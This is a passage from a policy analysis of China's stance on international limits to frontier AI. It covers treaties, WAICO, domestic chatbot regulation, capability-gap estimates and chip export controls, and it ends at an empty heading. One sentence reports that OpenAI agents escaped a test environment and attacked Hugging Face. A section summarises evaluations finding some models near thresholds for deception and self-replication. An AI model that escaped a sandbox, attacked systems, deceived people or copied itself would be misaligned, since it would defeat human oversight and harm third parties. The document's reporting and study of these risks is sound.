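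Lizzi Lee's question about what cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's compute is therefore a practical one for negotiators. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that each country wants to be sure the other can't gain a technological chokepoint over it. One possible answer is to make chips part of the bargain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on selling them to whole countries. China would get compute in return for openness about how it used the chips. But American officials would have to give up a restriction that they believe protects their lead, and Chinese officials would have to accept the checks.

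Some Chinese experts doubt the warnings about AI. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it is, but added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. If Chinese leaders agree with these experts, they think c, the chance of a catastrophe in the payoff model, is low, and they would race even against a rival they trusted. A promise of chips would not change their estimate of c.

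### Development as security

Chinese leaders expect AI to make the country richer and stronger, and a limit might keep AI from doing either. AI Plus is the government's strategy for spreading AI through the economy, the state, research and everyday life. Cowhig (2026) explains in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that it includes many policies rather than being a single fund or project. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out six areas for it, including scientific research and industry. By the middle of 2026 more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications.

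This policy reflects a different idea of security from the one in most treaty proposals. Drawing on the work of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, Baker and colleagues report that the Chinese government retreated from stricter AI safety proposals during a discussion in which one argument was that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Anyone who accepts that argument will not see a pause as the cautious choice. A country that gives up growth and military power to avoid an AI accident exposes itself to stronger countries, a danger Chinese leaders know from history.

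American power makes the argument more persuasive. Beijing is convinced that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*. Chen also wrote that a state whose algorithms find targets more precisely can gain the initiative on the battlefield, according to Dima (2026), *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, a Romanian article based on a Guardian report.

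But AI Plus is mostly about using AI, and most proposals for a halt would let people keep using existing models. Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China has concentrated on deploying cheap models slightly behind the frontier, largely because American export controls limit what else it can do. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A factory that runs on one of them would lose nothing when a training limit took effect. It would later miss out on better models, but so would its American competitors.

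This reply is weaker for the most ambitious parts of AI Plus, such as automated research and engineering, for which a cheap model slightly behind the frontier may not be good enough. China might also resist rules that stopped its companies from releasing open weights, because Xi has made open-source AI part of his offer to developing countries, though Chinese opinion on this is not uniform. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a risk framework released in September 2025 by China's most influential AI standards body reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

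### A quiet public

In the United States, campaigners, labour groups, parents and their lawyers press for limits on AI. Wang finds very little of this in China. She cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because censors remove articles that conflict with the state's aims. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised big-data surveillance and a planned national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

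Most of the organisations that might turn private worry into public pressure are also gone. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Company leaders have learned to be careful. The government recently barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal.

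Some criticism does get through, especially about job losses and scams. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not legally dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. The government moves quickly against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that make people emotionally dependent, but citizens can't organise to influence which harms it addresses.

No mass movement will push Xi towards a treaty, so China's position will depend on what a small number of leaders think of the danger. Those leaders would also face little public opposition if they decided to sign. Baker and colleagues note that American technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would give China America's lead in AI. A Chinese company would probably not campaign so openly against an agreement that the Party wanted.

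People who want a treaty disagree about whether it needs a strong AI safety community inside China. Some think it does, because leaders who have never worried about losing control of AI will see no reason to give anything up, and foreigners are badly placed to persuade them. Others argue, more cynically, that China's leaders could agree to stop building large new models without sharing anyone's fear of human extinction. Chinese regulators already see chatbots as a possible threat to political stability, and an American chatbot could threaten it as much as a Chinese one, so Beijing might happily block such models at home if Washington did the same.

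The cynical case is right that two governments can sign the same limit for different reasons. Its example is fear of subversive chatbots, but fear of cyberattack is a better basis for an agreement. A government that worries about what chatbots tell its citizens can censor its own models, block foreign ones and make people post under their real names, all without a treaty. Censorship can't protect its power grid from a foreign model that finds flaws in the grid's software.

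China also has more expertise on the subject than its public silence suggests. Sheehan and Singer found that the framework they studied, which sets out how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, shows rising concern about loss of control. But according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" in AI and generally treats it as the absence of whatever counts as control. Negotiators would have to agree on what the term means before they could agree on a limit.

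### Foreign inspectors

The other parties to a limit on training would want to check that China was complying, and the Party guards its secrets closely. In his September article, Chen warned that AI could help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data and trade secrets. In April he had listed espionage among six categories of threat to the country, as Trivium China reports in *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). A security ministry with these worries would probably regard a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre as a spy. This is inferred from the ministry's general outlook, which is weaker evidence than rejection of a concrete proposal would be.

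China admits inspectors when it has something to gain. China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* reports that the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and senior diplomats from 12 countries visited Jilin province between 31 August and 5 September 2026 to see sites where workers recover chemical weapons that Japan abandoned. The visit is a poor guide to whether China would accept AI inspections, because China invited the visitors and the weapons are evidence of another country's wrongdoing, whereas a data centre holds Chinese companies' most valuable secrets.

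A more promising reply is that inspectors might not need to see the secrets. Baker and colleagues describe devices, attached to AI chips, that could check what a data centre is doing without exposing its models, data or code. The devices would also have to satisfy American companies, which have just as much to hide from Chinese inspectors. But many of the technologies involved don't exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a government determined to cheat.

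Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation of any verification methods, but they are the least suited to China. Wang writes that the Chinese authorities sometimes make business executives disappear. An engineer there would therefore hesitate to tell a foreigner about a secret training run.

### How long an American promise lasts

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could abandon any agreement Trump had signed. Chinese negotiators can point to precedents such as the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The riskiest deal for China would be one that led it to buy American chips and neglect its own chip industry, since a later president could stop the sales.

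The repeated game described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At c = 5%, restraint needed a weight of at least 0.53 on the next round if each side noticed cheating at once. Let each round be a year, and suppose that China values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. If there is an even chance that the deal will end in any four-year presidential term, the chance in a single year is about 16%. This lowers the weight from 0.9 to about 0.76, which is still high enough for China to keep its word. But if cheating would go unnoticed for four years, the weight has to be at least 0.85, and the agreement fails. (The sum assumes that a departing president gives notice, so that both countries start racing again together.)

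In this example, quick detection offsets much of the risk from American unreliability. China also risks less than it might seem to, because if the United States left after two years, American developers would have lost those two years too. The agreement could reduce the risk further by having each side make its concessions in small steps, so that neither ever concedes much more than the other.

### Which agreements these reasons rule out

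| Reason to refuse | Agreements it makes harder | Agreements it hardly touches |
|---|---|---|
| China would stay behind | Verified limits that stop everyone in place or freeze each country's chips | A common ceiling; everything below verified limits |
| Restraint looks like containment | Verified limits while export controls stay; testing standards written without China | Shared principles; incident notification |
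| Growth and strength depend on AI | Verified limits, if they last; bans on military uses | A ban on AI-made biological weapons; incident notification |
| No public pressure for restraint | None directly, though leaders have less reason to seek verified limits | All of them, if leaders want one |
| Inspection is unwelcome | Verified limits; use bans that need inspections; testing that gives foreigners access to models | Shared principles |
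| A later president may withdraw | Verified limits, especially in exchange for chips | Agreements under which China gives up little |

Common testing standards are harder to classify than the table suggests. A Chinese laboratory could run an agreed test on its own model and report the result without giving foreigners access to it, but the Americans would then have to trust the result. Incident notification has a milder version of the same problem, because a government has to admit that something went wrong. Even so, Xi agreed to the incident channel within two weeks of the "Cold War playbook" editorial.

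### What China would gain from limits

According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, Chen's September article is one of the clearest accounts so far of how Chinese officials assess the dangers of AI. He wrote that adversaries who abuse AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". His main concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. As Cowhig summarises the ministry's concern, AI can now produce persuasive and apparently human argument so cheaply that it could threaten the Party's hold on power.

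These are strong reasons for rules, but the government can make most of the rules alone. Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. Similarly, a government that fears unrest over lost jobs can restrain employers through its own courts, whatever American companies do.

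China can't stop an American breakthrough through domestic regulation, so it would need an international agreement. According to Dima, Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to China's cybersecurity. If Chen is right, every further advance in such models increases the danger. A limit that bound both countries could slow those advances and give the country that is behind time to repair its defences.

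Experts quoted by Dima read Chen's article less hopefully. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not as a humanitarian concern. Kyle Chan thinks the warnings reflect a belief that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. A minister who believes this would want more capable Chinese models, at least for defence.

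Fear of American models can lead China to refuse an agreement or to accept one, depending on what it expects the United States to do. If the United States will keep building regardless, China's best protection is to build its own models and fix its software before someone attacks it. If the United States would stop provided China did too, the same fear is a reason to accept. After Trump's statement in Shenzhen, Chinese officials have little reason to expect such an offer, and without one, even a government that would welcome a verified limit has good reason to keep building.

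## What has China signed, proposed and enacted on AI?

China endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019 and supported UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Governments have written many more joint texts since, so there is some evidence of what China accepts when others propose a text. The table covers the main multilateral texts since 2023 and excludes bilateral agreements between the US and China. REAIM is a series of summits on the military use of AI.

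| Text | China | United States | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing; invites states to write policies on military AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nothing; recognises shared risks from frontier models |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Nothing; encourages safeguards for civilian AI |
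| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Nothing; ministers agree to work on thresholds for severe risks |
| UN resolution on capacity building, July 2024 | Proposed | Supported | Nothing; encourages help for developing countries |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Took no part | Signed, not ratified | Binds states that ratify to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
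| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Nothing; includes human control over nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | Nothing; principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Accepted without a vote | Accepted without a vote | The UN sets up both; states need only talk |
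| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Nothing; practical steps on military AI |
| UN vote appointing the panel's 40 members, February 2026 | For | Against | Nothing; the panel reports on the evidence |
| India summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing; voluntary cooperation |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Signed and ratified | Has not joined | Members run the organisation together |

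Only the Council of Europe convention and the agreement founding the new organisation are treaties, and neither limits the training of a frontier model. The United States signed the convention under President Joe Biden (DeepLearning.AI, *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*), but a signature without ratification doesn't bind it. China had no seat in the negotiations, so its absence was not a refusal. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024).

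The remaining eleven texts either state shared principles, the lowest step of the ladder, or create forums for governments to talk. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, but none of them committed to any specific action.

China stayed out of three texts that it could have joined, and the United States stayed out of four, all after Trump returned to office in January 2025. By this table alone, China does not appear less willing to sign than the United States.

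Of the statements China has not signed, the Seoul ministerial statement is the most awkward for anyone hoping for limits on frontier AI. China sent a delegation but did not sign. Ministers agreed to work towards shared thresholds for when a model's dangers would become severe without further safeguards, which is a first step towards common testing standards. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join 15 other developers in Seoul in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

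China's response to the military summits is harder to interpret. It declined to sign the 2024 blueprint, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden. So China may refuse to sign a document because of who wrote it or what else it says.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative and WAICO

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a non-binding statement of China's position. Its most concrete proposal is for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, according to the extracts in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Initiative also strongly emphasises national sovereignty and closing the gap between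 rich and poor countries in access to AI.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

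*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists 37 WAICO members as of August. SESEC counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Members include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Vietnam, but not India, South Korea or any G7 or EU country. China is the only member whose companies build AI models near the frontier.

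The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's summary of the agreement mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, impose a limit or punish a member. The organisation's first priority is capacity building, which means training, joint research and access to AI services for developing countries. Its second is to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and its third is to support the UN's work on AI. The RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia and several Central Asian states, adds harmonising technical standards to this list in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

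On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement to found the organisation, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it. The organisation had 38 founding members by then, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so one of the two dates may be a mistake.

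### A real offer, or a bid for influence?

Some evidence supports reading WAICO as an offer of common rules. Any state can join, and in November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to do so, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, though Xinhua is China's state news agency and had a strong incentive to report the praise.

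There is more evidence for the other reading. Xi presented the organisation as a response to calls from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It is outside the UN system, and Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. The second priority, matching buyers with suppliers, in practice helps Chinese companies find customers, since few other members have much to sell. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape the standards or adopt Chinese ones.

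Iran's requests at the first summit, held in Beijing in November, suggest what some members want. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, condemned technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", and called for action against military AI. A coalition with these aims is well suited to opposing American export controls, but has little reason to ask China, its largest supplier, to slow down.

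The two readings are partly compatible, since a country that wants influence over AI rules has to offer some. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. But influencing how AI is used is different from restraining its development. The Council has so far adopted no testing standard that Chinese frontier developers would find burdensome, though adopting one would be good evidence for the first reading.

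In October 2026, Guo defended a principle that could hinder a verified limit. According to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*, a Serbian report, he said that every country has the right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, and that China wants all countries' digital sovereignty to be respected. A cap on the largest training runs could leave that basic capacity intact. Foreign checks on a data centre would be much harder to reconcile with digital sovereignty, although China could consent to them by treaty, as sovereign states do when they accept any inspection.

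### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's rules at home are far more demanding than anything it has signed abroad. The central ones are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote with six other agencies. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that wants to launch a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion goes through roughly these steps:

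1. **Cleaning the data.** The company samples each source of training data. Under a technical document of 2024 that spells out the Measures, it must reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. **Testing the answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
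3. **Registration.** The company files its security assessment and details of its algorithm with the authorities, who can test the model themselves before they let it through. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.
4. **Labelling.** Since September 2025 companies have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Platforms must check for the marks.

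Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, watch for signs of emotional dependence, and bring in a human if a user spoke of suicide. In July, before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents in response.

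These rules mostly control content. The 31 risks concern what a model might say to a Chinese user, so a model could pass every test and still be able to help an expert design a pathogen or copy itself onto other computers. The Measures also exempt research and internal use. This means a Chinese developer can train a model of any size and use it inside the company without this review. The first draft, of April 2023, covered research and development, but regulators removed that provision after companies and scholars objected. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, they were not yet part of any public service. A similar accident in a Chinese laboratory would fall outside the Measures, though hacking is a crime in China.

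Chinese policy documents mention the dangers of frontier AI, but mostly as things to watch. The 2024 technical document tells companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no tests or thresholds for these risks. The September 2025 framework that Sheehan and Singer studied discusses loss of control at greater length, but it is voluntary. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Regulators could base binding frontier rules on that clause, but they have not yet done so.

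### "China has no guardrails"

Trump told CBS's 60 Minutes, in an interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, that the United States was leading and that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He said he didn't mind guardrails as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

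Trump's claim is false if it refers to AI products. A Chinese company needs state clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public, and no American federal law requires anything similar. The claim is much closer to the truth if he meant rules for frontier development. No published Chinese law caps the size of a training run or requires a developer to show before release that its model can't escape control or help build a weapon.

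By that standard, the United States has no federal guardrails either. California has had some since January 2026, when it began requiring the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. But Lautier points out in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that an executive order Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, including California's, in court.

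China's experience doesn't fit very well with the fear that regulation would leave a country a distant second in AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu became serious competitors while subject to the review described above. But content rules burden developers much less than a limit on training would, so this is better evidence about the effects of testing standards and use bans than about those of a pause.

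Lautier reports that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump replied that whatever Xi says becomes law in China, while his own word is strong but doesn't go quite that far. Xi could probably bind his country's companies to a treaty faster than any American president could, because no lawsuit or Congress would slow him down. He could also order a secret project, and no Chinese court or newspaper would expose it.

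### Testing for frontier dangers

Some Chinese laboratories test for these dangers, although no law requires it. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an evaluation of 18 models from China and abroad. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

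The researchers measured the models against two risk thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line is too dangerous to develop or deploy without exceptional measures. No model crossed the red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons.

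These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of mid-2025 were far weaker than today's, but the list of dangers remains more relevant. It closely resembles the lists that American and British evaluators use, so negotiators working on common testing standards would not have to persuade Chinese specialists that deception or self-replication is worth measuring. They would still have to agree on risk thresholds, which ministers started working on in Seoul without China.

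In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association. They promised, among other things, to have teams attack their own models to find weaknesses. Shanghai AI Lab can test a company's model and publish the result, but it can't stop the company from releasing the model. Neither can the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing research bodies that is China's counterpart to other governments' safety institutes.

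### What leaders and scientists have said

MIRI's July 2026 collection is the most convenient source for Chinese statements on loss of control. It opens with Xi's call, at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, for early warning and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind needed the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments".

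The scientists are blunter. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and spoke of existential risks. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. At an event with Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has long advised the government on AI governance, said at the same event that existing regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. All three help to lead the safety association.

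MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and it chose quotations that make one look attainable. Its extract from Xi's speech leaves out his warning against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times takes as a rebuke to American policy. La Verità reports that he also criticised American restrictions on chip exports. A negotiator would need to know about these criticisms too, because they suggest what China might ask for in return for an agreement. The collection also has smaller errors, such as miscounting the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration as thirty.

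None of the officials MIRI quotes proposes slowing, pausing or capping the training of frontier models. Zhang's "stop button" comes closest, but he was talking about people keeping the power to switch off a system. A government can support that while its companies build as fast as they can. Zeng did call for a pause, but he doesn't speak for the state.

The quotations are still evidence against the claim that China would refuse because its leaders have never taken loss of control seriously. Officials up to Xi have spoken publicly about this danger for three years. But speeches in any country are weak evidence of how much leaders would give up to avoid it. An equally hopeful memo about the United States could quote Trump's "I don't mind guardrails", broadcast eleven days before his speech in Shenzhen.

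## Could China overtake a United States that slowed down?

If the United States slowed down and China did not, China would still need time to catch up. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much:

months to parity = lead / (follower's pace − leader's pace)

Suppose that the United States leads China by six months of progress at the frontier's normal pace. If the United States drops to half that pace while China maintains it, China gains half a month every month and catches up after 12 months. If China also slows, to three quarters of the normal pace, catching up takes 24 months. If both countries run at half the normal pace, China never catches up.

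So Bessent's objection depends on how large the American lead is and how fast China could advance if the United States slowed down. Several groups have measured the lead, but China's pace in that case is much harder to know.

### How many months ahead?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In data to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

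The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models with closed ones since January 2026. This is an imperfect guide to China's position, because some open models are American and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Measuring the gap in index points also gives a longer estimate. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

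The two answers differ because developers release models at intervals, so the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower eight months earlier, so five months and eight months are both defensible estimates of the gap. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines.

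In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and many Americans concluded that the United States had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

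K3 had caught up on some tasks but not others. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that people's preferences put K3 first in a ranking of models that write the visible part of websites. But it got only about 39% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems where some American models scored close to 90%. According to *On Kimi K3*, a post on the blog thezvi, K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so it was probably about as good as people should have expected from China by then.

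The gap in hacking ability matters more for a treaty than the gap in web design. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American government institutes. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was gaining the ability to run any code, which the best American models achieved in 20 of 41 cases on average and K3 never achieved. In the second, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and K3 reached step 17, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

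The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

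A gap between US and Chinese models that looks small as a percentage can amount to months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% in October, the lowest on record. On Epoch's scale, where leading models scored a little under 160 in the spring, 3% is about 5 points, or four months of progress at the recent rate.

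The percentage gap is much larger on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a gap of 28%. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate of a six to seven month gap between two slightly older models, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. That forecast assumes that new American restrictions on chips and copying will work.

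### The chip constraint

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Export controls that began in October 2022 are a large part of the reason. Before the latest change, American rules required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

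Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others, and many did so from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026).

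On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is far below what a frontier training run uses. It still applies if a company rents through an intermediary or splits its work between linked data centres. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving Chinese-headquartered companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now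 generally need licences too.

Early signs suggest that the squeeze on China's access to chips is working. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If the 16 to 1 estimate includes rented chips, and China lost all of them, the ratio would rise to about 21 to 1.

China's alternative is to make its own chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, which requires rewriting software it built for Nvidia's. There is still one legal way to buy Nvidia chips. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let the company sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese buyers, but few orders have followed.

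### Do the controls help or hinder a deal?

Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department released its November rule while Trump was preparing to meet Xi in Asia. One can read this as bargaining. China wants something the United States can grant or withhold, and officials could loosen the controls without repealing the rule because they will consider licences case by case. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to The Vanguard USA, so Bessent is well placed to offer looser controls in his talks with Beijing and ask for something in return.

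This leverage may not last. Chinese developers that learn to work with Huawei's chips have less reason to want Nvidia's, and the few orders for the H200 suggest that offering older chips would gain the United States little.

The controls could also remove America's reason to seek a deal. In the worked model of the race, a country well ahead could prefer racing to mutual restraint, and the controls could move the United States closer to that position by widening its lead. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington told her a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how big it had to be. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

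McGuire argues the opposite. As long as China is close behind, he says, American politicians will find it very hard to regulate AI, and Chinese developers will cut corners on safety because they think they can catch up. His point about Chinese developers fits what Roussel and colleagues found about laggards. Chip controls may well make China less able to gain from cheating on an agreement while making the United States less interested in one. Which effect matters more depends on whether American leaders fear AI itself, since a president who fears only China has no reason to make a deal once the American lead is safe.

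### How the leader helps the follower

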